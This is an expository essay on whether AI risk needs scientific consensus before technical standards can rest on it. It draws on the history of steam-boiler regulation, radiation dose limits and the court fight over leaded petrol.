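# Whether AI Risk Needs Expert Surveys and Scientific Consensus Before It Can Support Technical Standards

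## What the question asks: consensus, surveys and standards

A technical standard is a written specification of how to build, test, measure or manage something. Standards set the size of A4 paper, the strength of lift cables and how laboratories measure lead in drinking water. Standards bodies, governments and companies now write them for artificial intelligence. Some AI harms, such as fraud with cloned voices, are already common. Others, such as humans losing control of highly capable systems on a large scale, lie mostly in the future, and researchers disagree about how likely they are.

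On one view, AI risk cannot justify serious technical standards until there is a scientific consensus about it that people outside the field can see. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, hopes for a consensus "robust enough to motivate serious technical standards", while sceptics answer that estimates of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to inform policy. Others think that standards do not depend on such agreement. Cotra's wording presents consensus as one thing that could lead to standards. People disagree about whether it is the only one, and the answer depends on what "consensus", "needed" and "standard" mean, since each word has several meanings.

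### The basic terms

Scientific consensus is general agreement among the researchers competent on a question, reached through accumulated evidence and criticism. For example, scientists agree that a lack of vitamin C causes scurvy. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025), which urges one of the largest AI conferences to organise such agreement, defines the term in much the same way. Consensus does not require a vote, and a few dissenters do not undo it. It becomes a public scientific consensus once outsiders can see it through surveys, reviews, assessment reports or official statements, which in a small field may happen years after the specialists agree.

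An expert survey is a questionnaire that collects individual specialists' judgements at one time. For example, a dental association might ask several hundred dentists how often a healthy adult needs a check-up. The result shows how opinion is spread across the profession, but it cannot show whether the dentists have good evidence, and most of them may be repeating what they learned as students. A Delphi study questions participants anonymously over several rounds, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their answers.

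An assessment panel is a group of scientists appointed by a government, academy or international body to review the evidence and report how much researchers know and how certain they are. One example is the committee that advises a health ministry on childhood vaccines. AI researchers most often cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988, as a model. According to Bommasani, IPCC authors reach agreement through debate, without voting. When they can't agree, they use a fixed set of likelihood terms to convey the uncertainty and may present rival interpretations. AI has a partial counterpart in the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bommasani classes it as a synthesis of evidence, meaning that its authors identify existing agreement rather than try to create it.

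Expert panels can make agreement look stronger or broader than it is. *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2012), a study of scientists who had to set a maximum acceptable dose of radiation, starts by observing that experts have many reasons to hide their differences and endorse a joint position. Bommasani, who admires the IPCC, reports a related criticism that authors seeking consensus tend to focus on numerical estimates of expected outcomes, where agreement is easiest, and may play down extreme possibilities. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so an AI panel could produce a solid consensus report that says little about the risks that prompted the debate.

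Technical standards cover more than the phrase "serious technical standards" suggests. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies work, defines them in *Circular No. A-119* to include vocabulary, test methods, sampling procedures, data formats and management practices, as well as dimensions and performance. The definition excludes codes of ethics and standards of personal conduct. An agreed list of terms for reporting AI incidents would qualify, and it could be written without a settled view of catastrophe. OMB generally expects agencies to scrutinise standards for naming and measuring things less closely than standards with less objective content. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

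### The other meaning of consensus

Standards bodies often use the word "consensus", but they rarely mean scientific consensus. The usual definition comes from Guide 2, a shared vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, reproduces it in *consensus* (2013). It defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on a point of substance from any important group among the interests concerned. It also requires a process in which the committee seeks to take every party's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. A note adds that consensus need not imply unanimity.

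OMB's definition is shorter: "general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity", with fair, impartial, open and transparent handling of comments and objections. The circular lists consensus as one of five attributes of a voluntary consensus standards body. The others are openness to interested parties, a balance of interests with no single one dominating, due process and an appeals procedure. These attributes describe a good negotiation, and a body could have all five without including any toxicologists or computer scientists, although in practice most committees recruit people who know the subject.

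Under the rules ISO/IEC (2026) publish for their committees, consensus can be far from scientific agreement. The committee's leadership judges whether consensus exists, and decides case by case which interests count as concerned. An objection is "sustained" only if an important part of those interests maintains it at minuted meetings. The leadership must try in good faith to resolve a sustained objection, but need not succeed. The draft then goes to national standards bodies, which have one vote each. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments. If forty participating members vote and nobody else does, thirty can pass a draft over the technical objections of the other ten.

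People who disagree about the science can still reach consensus on a text. Suppose a committee is drafting the warning label for a household solvent. One toxicologist thinks the fumes cause asthma in one user in a thousand, and another thinks one in a million. The manufacturer's delegate doubts that they cause any, but wants to print the same label for every country. All of them can accept "open a window while using this product" without changing their minds about asthma.

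Scientists can also agree on a limit without the agreement of every interested party. ACGIH, an American association of occupational health professionals, publishes limits on workplace exposure to chemicals and physical agents. Its expert committees review the peer-reviewed literature and give a scientific opinion on the exposure that nearly all workers can undergo repeatedly without harm. ACGIH's *TLV/BEI Position Statement* states that these limits are not consensus standards, because nobody has sought a position acceptable to every interested party or asked whether industry can afford to comply. Since either kind of agreement can exist without the other, from here on "standards-body consensus" means a committee's agreement on its text, and "scientific consensus" keeps the meaning given earlier.

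Standards bodies claim a loose link with science. In the 1976 version of Guide 2, ISO (1976) defined a standard as a document "based on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience". The 2004 version, which Electropedia's *standard* (2013) reproduces, moved the phrase into a note saying that standards *should* have this basis. Another Electropedia entry connects the two meanings of consensus more closely. It defines an "acknowledged rule of technology" as a provision that a majority of representative experts accept as reflecting the state of the art. Under the same entry, a text made through consultation and consensus procedures is presumed to be such a rule when the committee approves it. This presumption is convenient for a judge or buyer who cannot poll the experts, but it deserves some suspicion for contested risks, because the experts' agreement is itself in doubt.

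### Agreeing on the hazard, the size of the harm, or the precaution

A claim that scientists agree or disagree about a risk may concern whether the hazard exists, how likely and severe it is, or whether a given precaution is sensible. Scientists can agree on a precaution well before they agree on the size of the harm.

Take the fire doors in a block of flats, heavy self-closing doors that hold back flame and smoke for perhaps half an hour. Two engineers accept that fires happen and that such doors slow them. They differ on how likely a serious fire is over the life of the building: one says 10%, the other 0.5%. Say, with invented figures, that the doors cost £20,000 and would prevent £5 million of loss if a fire came. Writing *p* for the probability of a fire, *L* for the loss prevented and *C* for the cost, the doors are worth buying on average when

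$$pL > C, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C}{L} = \frac{20{,}000}{5{,}000{,}000} = 0.4\%.$$

Both engineers' estimates are above 0.4%, so both want the doors, even though the estimates differ by a factor of twenty. More fire statistics might bring the estimates closer together but would not change the decision.

The example also shows where this stops working. A second staircase that costs £200,000 and prevents the same loss as the doors has a higher break-even probability, 4%. Because the two engineers disagree about the likelihood of fire, one wants the staircase and the other does not. A third engineer who put the chance of fire at 0.1% would refuse even the doors. The people deciding can therefore agree on a precaution only if their estimates fall on the same side of its break-even point. Cheap precautions against large losses easily meet this condition, but expensive ones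 often do not, and in those cases the estimates are worth arguing over.

Some agreements are about method. In an example Bommasani takes from the International AI Safety Report, experts broadly agree that the danger of releasing an AI model openly should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what people can already do without it. They still dispute how large that added risk is. Scientific agreement could therefore support a standard for how developers assess marginal risk, but not yet one that sets the largest acceptable amount.

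*Bridging the Gap* (2021) makes a general case for "incompletely theorized agreements" on AI policy, in which groups with different underlying concerns support the same policy without settling their dispute. The paper recommends them where action is urgent and theoretical agreement is not close, but it acknowledges their weaknesses. Loose wording can hide the fact that the parties never agreed on a policy, and the agreement may break down when a new question arises. It may also become one more statement of broad AI principles with little effect, so the paper recommends tying such agreements to concrete, actionable goals. The paper also acknowledges a problem that is harder to avoid, which is that calling for such an agreement assumes AI issues are urgent, and some of the people whose support it needs will dispute that.

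Agreement on the size of a harm does not determine what precautions to take. ACGIH gives regulators a view on the exposure most workers can tolerate, and leaves feasibility and other risk-management questions to them. Two people with the same estimate of a danger may still disagree about precautions because one of them minds the danger more or would have to pay for the precautions.

### Needed for what

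The word "needed" is also ambiguous. Scientific consensus might be needed to justify a standard rationally, to make it lawful, or to get it adopted and obeyed.

The fire door example concerns rational justification. A decision-maker needs enough evidence to judge that a precaution's benefits justify its burdens, and the amount varies with the precaution. A standard of proof specifies how strong the evidence must be before an action is justified or lawful. A high standard reduces false alarms but leaves more real hazards uncontrolled. In a false alarm, regulators control a hazard, or nearly do, and researchers later find it absent or negligible. Scientific consensus is a very high standard of proof, and it would be odd to demand it equally for a reporting form and for a ban. Still, a decision-maker without expertise has few better guides than expert agreement, which is part of Bommasani's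 case for pursuing consensus. He accepts that governments can make important policy without consulting scientists but considers this fraught.

Legal requirements depend on the country and the statute. In the United States, the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 tells federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards in place of standards written only for government, unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. The Federal Register's *Revision of OMB Circular No. A-119* (2016) announced the current version of the circular that explains how agencies should do this. "Consensus" here means agreement reached through a standards body's process. If no suitable standard exists, an agency may write its own and report its reasons. Agencies also keep their statutory power to decide what level of risk is acceptable. The factors OMB lists for choosing a standard include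 its effectiveness, the protection it gives, its costs and changes in the state of knowledge, but not scientific consensus. A particular statute can set a stricter requirement, and a court may then have to decide whether the agency's evidence meets it. International trade law includes an intermediate test. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, a country may go beyond the international standard if it has a "scientific justification", which requires much less than agreement among all scientists.

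Visible consensus matters most for the practical task of getting a standard adopted and obeyed. A legislator facing a hostile industry can point to a panel's report more easily than to a pile of papers. Bommasani accordingly asks that a consensus process be legitimate, meaning that it is open and its participants have expertise, and credible, meaning that it is grounded in evidence and free from outside coercion. But people also follow standards because a customer or an insurer requires it, or because a single rule is cheaper to follow than twelve. Some governments even use ACGIH's exposure limits as standards, although ACGIH says it did not design them for that purpose.

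### Process standards and performance standards

How much agreement a standard needs also depends on what it requires. A process standard prescribes steps, such as testing, documenting or reporting. A performance standard sets a limit or result, such as a maximum dose or failure rate, and leaves the method open. A performance standard for the fire door might require it to survive thirty minutes in a test furnace, while a process standard might require the manufacturer to test a sample from each batch and the building's owner to inspect the hinges every six months. OMB contrasts performance standards with a third type, prescriptive standards, which may specify the design or materials, such as the thickness of the timber. It tells agencies to prefer performance standards where feasible because they give firms more freedom in how to comply.

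That preference assumes that someone can specify the right result and measure it, but both may be impossible for a poorly understood hazard. ACGIH warns that some of its limits may apply to exposures for which no validated measuring method yet exists, which would make enforcement very difficult. A process standard requires less knowledge, because the people writing it must agree only on where to look for problems and what to record. Those records may later provide the evidence for a limit. However, a firm can complete every step and still sell something dangerous.

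Bommasani gives two examples of AI rules based on CyBench, a set of hacking tasks for testing AI agents. The first would require developers to run the test and report the scores. Researchers could support this while disagreeing about how dangerous any given score is. The second would require developers to put protections in place if their agents score highly, so someone has to set a capability threshold, the level of AI ability at which stated safeguards become required. Disagreement about the size of the risk begins to matter with the second rule, because a threshold set too low burdens harmless systems and one set too high takes effect only after the damage is done.

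Either rule can include a review clause in case it proves wrong, which obliges or allows officials to change the rule as evidence arrives. OMB asks agencies to review the standards in their regulations every three to five years, and sooner for urgent reasons of health, safety or technological change. An AI test can go out of date within months of its release, so early reviews would probably become routine for AI standards.

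## Steam boilers and radiation: standards written while the cause of harm was disputed, 1830 to 1959

American steamboats began exploding in 1816, and engineers disagreed about the cause for decades. The first fatal explosion scalded the crew of the *Washington* near Marietta, Ohio. Over the next three decades, about 230 boats blew up, 185 of them on western rivers, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*.

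In 1817 a panel appointed by Philadelphia's city council consulted scientists but reached no firm conclusion about why boilers burst. It still recommended that each boiler have two safety valves, one of them locked against tampering, and pass a pressure test like the one for gun barrels. The panel also wanted boat builders to copy gunpowder manufacturers, who used a weak wall or roof to direct the force of an accidental blast. The state legislature ignored the recommendations, and Congress did not make pressure tests compulsory for another thirty-five years.

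### What the Franklin Institute tested

In the 1830s, people disagreed about why steam boilers exploded. One theory was that water touching red-hot iron broke down and gave off hydrogen, which then ignited. Another was that overheated plates turned any water added to the boiler into steam so fast that the boiler burst. Some engineers suspected weak metal. Others thought that a gradual rise in ordinary steam pressure could burst a boiler once it exceeded what the boiler could bear, but western steamboat men insisted that only a sudden jump in pressure could do it. A crew that believed the western theory had little reason to worry about a slow build-up.

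The Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society founded in 1824 to spread technical knowledge among craftsmen, began studying boiler explosions in 1830. Its committee thought regulation was overdue, but that nobody would enact it without some understanding of why boilers exploded. The institute could not afford experiments, so it planned to send out questionnaires and look for patterns in the answers. The Secretary of the Treasury, Samuel Ingham, read about the work in a newspaper and agreed to pay about $1,500 for tests. Invention & Technology describes this as the first federal money advanced for private research.

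The experimenters built a small glass boiler, so they could watch the water, and a larger iron one enclosed in a brick furnace. To test the theory about overheated plates, they injected water into a hot boiler. The pressure fell, and it fell further when they injected more. They found that overheating was dangerous for a different reason, because repeated heating and cooling weakened metal that water did not cover. In an abandoned quarry they fed steam gradually into a boiler until it exploded, which disproved the western theory. The committee also dismissed the hydrogen theory as impossible, although engineers went on discussing it. Meanwhile, a second group under the chemist Walter Johnson built a machine to measure how heat affected the strength of iron, steel and copper.

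Some safety equipment turned out to be unreliable. French law required steamboat boilers to carry plugs of an alloy that melted at a set temperature, sounding an alarm or releasing steam. The rule was sensible in principle, but the institute found that steam pressure could squeeze some of the metals out of the alloy, leaving a mixture that gave less protection. Alexander Dallas Bache, who supervised the experiments, solved this by enclosing the alloy in a tube that let in heat but not pressure.

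*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power*, by the historian John G. Burke, describes a similar problem with gauge cocks, the small taps that crews opened to find the water level. The institute's investigators found that the taps did not show the true level, and that a glass tube was much more reliable if kept free of sediment. A contributor to *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, an online discussion that quotes Burke's passage, suggests a likely reason. Water in a high-pressure boiler flashes into steam as it leaves the tap, and only an experienced operator can tell this from steam drawn directly from the boiler.

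The institute reported on explosions in 1836 and on materials in 1837. It had ruled out some causes and shown that others were enough to cause an explosion, but it had not traced all explosions to a single cause. Disagreement continued for decades after the reports. A magazine article from March 1872, included in the archive *Boiler Explosions*, was still rebutting a theory of "explosive electricity".

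### The weak law of 1838 and the stronger one of 1852

The institute recommended inspections and certificates, minimum standards for safety devices and crews, and penalties for breaking the rules. Congress did not act at first. Daniel Webster quoted one member's view that government should attend to its own business and let the people attend to theirs. In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati. By the best estimates, it carried more than three hundred passengers, of whom 117 survived. Congress passed a steamboat act that summer.

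Under the 1838 U.S. act, federal district judges appointed the inspectors (Stein, 1992, *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*). The act required them to inspect a boat only "when called upon for that purpose" and to give the owner or master a certificate. It provided almost no means of stopping a boat that failed inspection. "The Law Didn't Work" is the closing chapter of Brockman's book about the explosions and the politics around them.

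The act of August 1852 created a Steamboat Inspection Service under the Treasury. Inspectors had to examine passenger steamers at least once a year and test their boilers hydrostatically, by filling them with water and pumping up the pressure. Engineers and pilots needed licences. The act also limited working pressure, and a correspondent in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law at the West* complained that the limit of 110 pounds per square inch burdened high-pressure boats. Before the act, he wrote, there had been no limit, and crews who did not want to lose a race would hang extra weights on the valves.

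The evidence on deaths is thin but suggests that the stronger law helped. *Steamboat Act of 1852* reports that seven explosions killed more than seven hundred people in the eight months before the act. A later letter in Scientific American recalls that disasters had been "constantly on the increase" before the law and that comparatively few explosions had happened since, but this is one man's impression rather than a count. The eight months before the act were also exceptionally bad, which is partly why Congress acted, so deaths would probably have fallen afterwards under any law. A proper comparison would need yearly deaths per passenger or per boat. It would also have to account for the ferries, tugs, towing boats and steamers under 150 tons that the act exempted, according to Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors*. Inspection also did not prevent the worst explosion, that of the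 *Sultana* on the Mississippi in 1865, which killed more than a thousand people.

Scientific disagreement explains little of the sixteen-year gap between the institute's first report and the 1852 act. Congress already had the findings and a list of rules in 1836. It was unwilling to interfere with private business, and deaths seem to have changed members' minds more than experiments did. Even then, practical engineers resisted some of the technology. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes an automatic warning device, perfected in 1850, that failed within the new inspection service.

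The federal laws covered steamboats and left factory boilers to the states. An 1872 act in the Maryland State Archives required yearly inspection of stationary boilers of three horsepower or more, with a hydrostatic test at least 25% above the permitted steam pressure. Massachusetts went further in 1907, two years after a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, and set detailed rules for boiler construction. Other states wrote different rules, so a boiler could be legal in one state and illegal in another. In response, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) wrote a single model code, first published in 1914–15, which was voluntary until a state adopted it. By then engineers understood boilers far better than in 1836, and the immediate reason for a common standard was the cost of having so many different ones.

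### How a safety factor works

Boiler rules could tolerate doubt about causes because they relied on a safety factor, the ratio between the load that would break something and the load it is allowed to carry. Take a cylindrical boiler of diameter *D* with walls of thickness *t*, made of metal that tears at a stress *S*. For each inch of the boiler's length, steam at pressure *p* pushes the two halves apart with a force of *pD*. The two walls together resist with a force of up to 2*St*. The boiler bursts when the forces are equal, so its bursting pressure is

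$$p_{\text{burst}} = \frac{2St}{D}.$$

Suppose a boiler is 55 inches in diameter, with walls half an inch thick and metal that tears at 55,000 pounds per square inch. Ignoring weaknesses at the seams, its bursting pressure is 1,000 pounds per square inch. With a safety factor of five, the owner may run it at no more than 200 pounds per square inch.

Suppose this boiler, designed to burst at 1,000 pounds and worked at 200, has several defects. The metal is 20% weaker than the maker claimed, which lowers the bursting pressure to 800 pounds. Corrosion has removed a quarter of the wall, which lowers it to 600, and overheating has removed a third of the remaining strength, which leaves 400. That is still twice the working pressure. The inspector does not need to know which defect is present, or which would have caused an explosion, because the same margin covers all of them up to a point. A hydrostatic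 test at 250 pounds, 25% above the working pressure, then checks that at least some of the margin exists. The test is fairly safe because water stores little energy under pressure, so a boiler that fails tends to leak or split instead of exploding.

The method does require engineers to know roughly what breaks a boiler and how far conditions can depart from what they expect. If the hydrogen theory had been right, the burning gas could have instantly multiplied the pressure several times and used up most or all of a fivefold margin. A cold-water test would not have revealed this danger. The institute's experiments ruled out the stranger explanations, which made it more reasonable to trust a margin against ordinary pressure and weak metal. They also showed that boilers could be tested to destruction under realistic conditions, whereas a test of an AI system may reveal little about its behaviour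 in other settings.

### Radiation: from a tolerated dose to no safe dose

Protection committees set early radiation limits in much the same way. The most visible injuries from X-rays and radium were burns, and in 1934 the committees recommended a "tolerance dose", a daily exposure they believed a healthy worker could take without harm. They set it at a small fraction of the dose that reddens the skin. This method works if the harm does not occur below some dose.

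Geneticists came to doubt that there was a safe dose of radiation, because experiments on fruit flies suggested that it caused mutations in proportion to the dose, however small. In 1956 the genetics panel of the US National Academy of Sciences took this view of inherited damage and called for a limit on the average dose to the whole population. *Masking Disagreement among Experts* examines how the panel's members handled their own differences, and the panel's report should not be taken as proof that they agreed on the size of the harm. In 1959 the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of specialists, published recommendations that included keeping doses "as low as practicable".

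Regulators came to apply the same assumption to cancer. Under the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, the added risk is proportional to the dose down to zero. Regulators still look for a threshold for burns and other direct tissue damage, and set the limit below it. They use LNT for cancer and inherited damage, which occur at random and become more likely, but no more severe, as the dose rises.

A worked example shows how the assumption turns evidence about high doses into a limit for low ones. The rem is a unit of radiation dose that allows for how much damage different kinds of radiation do. Suppose that 10,000 people each receive 100 rem, and that 500 more of them die of cancer than would otherwise be expected. These figures are invented, though the resulting risk is close to the estimates regulators use. The added risk is 5% at 100 rem, so under LNT the risk per rem is

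$$k = \frac{0.05}{100} = 0.0005.$$

A person who receives 0.1 rem therefore has an added risk of 0.0005 × 0.1 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. A regulator can also work backwards from an acceptable risk. If society will accept an added risk of 1 in 20,000 for each year of exposure, the yearly limit is 0.00005 ÷ 0.0005 = 0.1 rem. Scientists can estimate *k*, given the assumption, but somebody still has to choose the acceptable risk. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) revised its rules in 1991, it set the limit for workers so that their risk of dying from radiation-induced cancer roughly matched the risk of death in other industries.

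Nobody can easily check the result by counting cancers at 0.1 rem. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers anyway, a figure the NRC takes from a National Academies report. In a group of *N* people, chance alone makes the number of such deaths vary with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{N \times 0.2 \times 0.8} = 0.4\sqrt{N}.$$

Suppose researchers want the extra deaths to be at least twice this variation. At 100 rem, the extra deaths number 0.05*N*, and a group of 256 people is large enough. At 1 rem they need 2.56 million people, and at 0.1 rem they need 256 million, about three-quarters of the US population. Each tenfold cut in the dose multiplies the required group size by a hundred. These figures assume that the researchers know the normal cancer rate exactly and can ignore differences in smoking and diet, so a real study would be harder. If regulators needed direct evidence of harm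 at the doses a radiation limit covers, they might never be able to set one.

Regulators admitted that their radiation standards rested on an unproven assumption. The NRC wrote in 1991 that whether cancers occur at very low doses, and in proportion to the dose, was "not firmly established". It adopted the linear no-threshold (LNT) model as a matter of policy, because nobody had convincing evidence of a threshold or a full understanding of the effects of low doses. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had announced in 1957 that its standards could change with new knowledge or experience.

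### The dispute over low doses

Critics of LNT argue that cells repair DNA and adapt to small doses, so the risk per rem may be lower at low doses, or even zero. Some also claim that a little radiation is good for people, an idea called hormesis. Partly on this ground, critics filed three petitions in 2015 asking the NRC to abandon LNT, raise the yearly limit for workers from 5 rem to 10, and apply the same limit to the public. The NRC refused in 2021, saying it had found no compelling evidence for using hormesis in regulation and that no authoritative scientific advisory body supported doing so.

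Defenders of LNT reply that cellular repair is efficient but imperfect, and that nothing suggests it deals differently with tumours caused by radiation and those that arise on their own. They can also point to atomic bomb survivors, whose cancer risk is proportional to dose down to about 10 rem. Below that level, chance and small biases increasingly obscure the result. A 2020 analysis concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem, well under the yearly limit for workers. This evidence makes a threshold high enough to justify looser limits unlikely, though it does not prove LNT.

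Much of the practical dispute is about a rule based on the model, "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which requires nuclear plants to reduce doses below the legal limit where this is reasonable. In Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), the health physicist Emily Caffrey calls the principle "a fair idea" that in practice forced companies to adopt ever stricter measures, because people disagree about what is reasonable. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, says that without it companies would lose an incentive to keep up the practices that protect workers and the public. Both may be right, since a rule with no clear stopping point can prevent some harm and still waste money.

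In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider both the linear no-threshold (LNT) model and the principle of keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). The order criticised the model as lacking a "sound scientific basis", the American Institute of Physics reports, and told the agency to consider fixed limits instead. In July 2026 the NRC responded with a proposed rule, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*. The agency keeps the linear model as "the most appropriate available consensus model" and rejects a regime in which doses under a fixed limit count as harmless, because there is no scientific consensus on a threshold for cancer. However, it proposes to remove ALARA from its regulations.

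The proposal would keep the general limits at 5 rem a year for workers and 0.1 rem for the public. Below those limits, plants would have to take stronger precautions as doses passed set levels, rather than whatever precautions were judged reasonable. The proposal would also let some workers exceed the yearly limit if their total over several years stayed within bounds, and let plants apply for higher public limits case by case.

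The agency says that firms often spend far more to avoid a given dose than is worthwhile under its own guidance, and that ALARA may do more harm than the radiation by holding back nuclear power. But in its draft analysis, it estimates that the industry would save only about $9.5 million a year, which is small for an industry that builds reactors costing billions, though it says it could not quantify every benefit. Existing plants could keep their present programmes. The stronger argument for the change is probably that designers of new reactors want to know how much shielding is enough.

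Katy Huff, a nuclear engineer, argues in the American Nuclear Society's *Katy Huff on the impact of loosening radiation regulations* (2026) that loosening the rules without new research will not speed up nuclear construction, and that the commissioners "need better data before they act". The NRC's chairman, Nieh (2026), refused a senator's request to extend the comment period, which closed on 31 August. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the agency published a final rule on licensing hearings under the same order on 3 November. The agency had apparently not published the final radiation rule by early December.

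The law helps to explain why LNT survived a president's opposition. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) notes that the agency had already decided to keep LNT in its 2015 to 2021 review and that little new evidence had appeared since, so keeping the model makes the new rule easier to defend. The NRC could adopt LNT in 1991 while admitting that the science was unsettled, but by its own account it would have needed an alternative with consensus behind it to drop the model in 2026.

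The limits have also been hard to tighten. Around 1990 the ICRP cut its recommended limit for workers from 5 rem a year to an average of 2, but the NRC kept 5. In 2012 its commissioners rejected a staff recommendation to begin work on a lower limit, and in 2016 the agency abandoned a wider revision, partly because it judged the existing rules adequate.

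## Leaded petrol, saccharin and benzene: how much proof a rule needed in the 1970s

During the 1970s, Congress gave federal agencies new powers over industrial chemicals. Manufacturers challenged the resulting rules in court, so judges had to decide how much evidence a rule needed. They upheld a rule on leaded petrol in 1976 and struck down one on benzene in 1980, although researchers were more certain that benzene caused leukaemia than that lead from car exhausts was making anyone ill. For saccharin, an artificial sweetener, Congress had set the standard of proof in advance, but suspended that standard after the public objected to the result.

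### Leaded petrol and the word "endanger"

Refiners had added lead to petrol since 1923 because it raises the octane rating, which lets engines run at higher compression. Nobody disputed that lead in large amounts causes anaemia, paralysis and death, or that cars produced most of the lead in the air. The dispute was over how much exhaust lead reached people's blood, and whether that amount hurt them. Adults got most of their lead from food, and small children in old houses swallowed flakes of lead paint, so researchers struggled to isolate the share that came from petrol. They had no comparison group that breathed lead-free air, and could not ethically give people harmful doses.

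In November 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to cut lead to an average of half a gram per gallon over five years. The D.C. Circuit appeals court settled the dispute over the order in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), which reviews the agency's evidence. EPA treated 40 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood as a warning level, but admitted that this was not a sharp line between health and disease. The US Public Health Service regarded 80 micrograms as unequivocal poisoning and wanted doctors to evaluate anyone above 50 immediately.

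The agency then estimated how much lead in the air would bring an adult to the warning level. In an earlier experiment, a volunteer who took in 600 micrograms of lead a day with his food had reached a blood level of 40. The body absorbs about a tenth of the lead it swallows, so he was absorbing 60 micrograms a day. An ordinary diet with 300 micrograms would supply 30 of those, and the air would have to supply the other 30. If a person breathes 20 cubic metres of air a day and absorbs 30% of the lead in it, the necessary concentration *c*, in micrograms per cubic metre, is given by

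$$20 \times 0.30 \times c = 30, \quad \text{so} \quad c = 5.$$

Parts of several large American cities had concentrations like this. But the answer depends on the assumptions. EPA also tried a smaller volume of air, 15 cubic metres, and absorption rates from 17% to 37%. Across those values *c* ranges from about 4 to about 12, and the upper figure is more than twice the concentration in the most polluted urban areas.

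Two experiments supported the calculation. In Albany, volunteer prisoners spent 23 hours a day in a chamber whose air contained 10.9 micrograms of lead per cubic metre. Their average blood lead rose from about 20 to 37 in eighteen weeks, while the average barely changed in a control group on the same diet. In the other experiment, researchers put a traceable form of lead in a man's food to distinguish it from the lead he breathed. They concluded that 28% of the lead in his blood came from the air, which was no dirtier than the air in many cities. Preliminary results from a second man agreed, but two men are a very small sample.

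Surveys of the general population were harder to interpret. Within a city, people who breathed more lead had more of it in their blood, but comparisons between cities showed no such pattern. EPA relied on the comparisons within cities, arguing that neighbours eat similar food. This was sensible, but a critic could fairly suspect the agency of choosing the data that suited it.

EPA also suspected that children were swallowing lead from exhausts after it settled as dust. About half of children between one and three eat things that are not food, and dust in residential parts of cities contained some 1,600 parts per million of lead, compared with a usual range of 2 to 200. In Newark, children who lived within 100 feet of a busy road had more lead in their blood than those who lived further away. A scientist at the Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, tested the idea on eight children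 whom doctors suspected of having absorbed too much lead. He looked in their faeces for an isotope that is more common in fallout dust than in paint, and found no more of it than in normal children. EPA replied that he had not measured the isotope in the children's food or air, and that eight children were too few to represent all others. EPA called the dust theory a hypothesis and used it only as secondary support.

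Ethyl, other additive makers and refiners sued EPA. The Clean Air Act let the agency control a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". The companies argued that these words required proof that lead from petrol had by itself caused actual harm. Ethyl added that the harm must at least be probable. A panel of three judges agreed with the companies in January 1975 and overturned the regulations as arbitrary and capricious, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1975). The full court reheard the case and upheld the regulations in 1976 by five votes to four.

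Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, reasoned that "endanger" in its ordinary sense does not require an injury, since a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it. Another section of the same act let EPA list a pollutant only if it had an "adverse effect" on health, and Wright inferred that Congress had chosen a less demanding test for fuel additives. He also refused to set a minimum probability. Danger, he wrote, combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so a small chance of a grave harm can qualify, as can a large chance of a lesser one. An agency could draw conclusions from trends, theoretical projections and preliminary data, but not from "hunches or wild guesses".

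Wright also rejected Ethyl's argument that EPA had to show that lead from petrol was harmful by itself. Suppose that air and food each add 30 micrograms of lead to every 100 grams of a person's blood. Neither source is dangerous alone, but together they raise the level to 60, which is. On Ethyl's reading, EPA could never have regulated lead in petrol on health grounds.

The 1975 panel stated the losing side's view of the law most clearly. It said that EPA had misread "will endanger" and that the agency's evidence did not support the rule. In 1976 the dissenters also objected that EPA had relied on studies the companies had no proper chance to criticise. The majority went through these studies one by one and replied that EPA had put them in its public file, in most cases months before it issued the rule.

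The majority asked only whether EPA's decision had a rational basis. It did not claim that EPA was right about the science, and said that on the same 10,000-page record it might well have upheld a decision *not* to regulate lead. Chief Judge David Bazelon, who voted with the majority, doubted that "technically illiterate judges" should weigh scientific evidence. He wanted courts to make sure that agencies reasoned in the open, where scientists could find the mistakes. Judge Harold Leventhal replied that judges had a duty to learn enough to recognise an irrational decision, but neither he nor Bazelon asked for a consensus of experts.

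Later survey data supported EPA on the question the industry had contested most. Annest and colleagues (1983) analysed blood samples from a national health survey and found that Americans' average blood lead fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, in step with the amount of lead used in petrol. They concluded that the reduction in petrol lead was the most likely explanation. The health rule was not the only reason for that reduction. Lead also ruins catalytic converters, and a separate EPA regulation, described in the court's *Amoco* opinion on Justia, dealt with lead-free petrol for cars fitted with them. That regulation took effect in July 1974, so sales of leaded petrol would have fallen as people replaced their cars, even if Ethyl had won its case.

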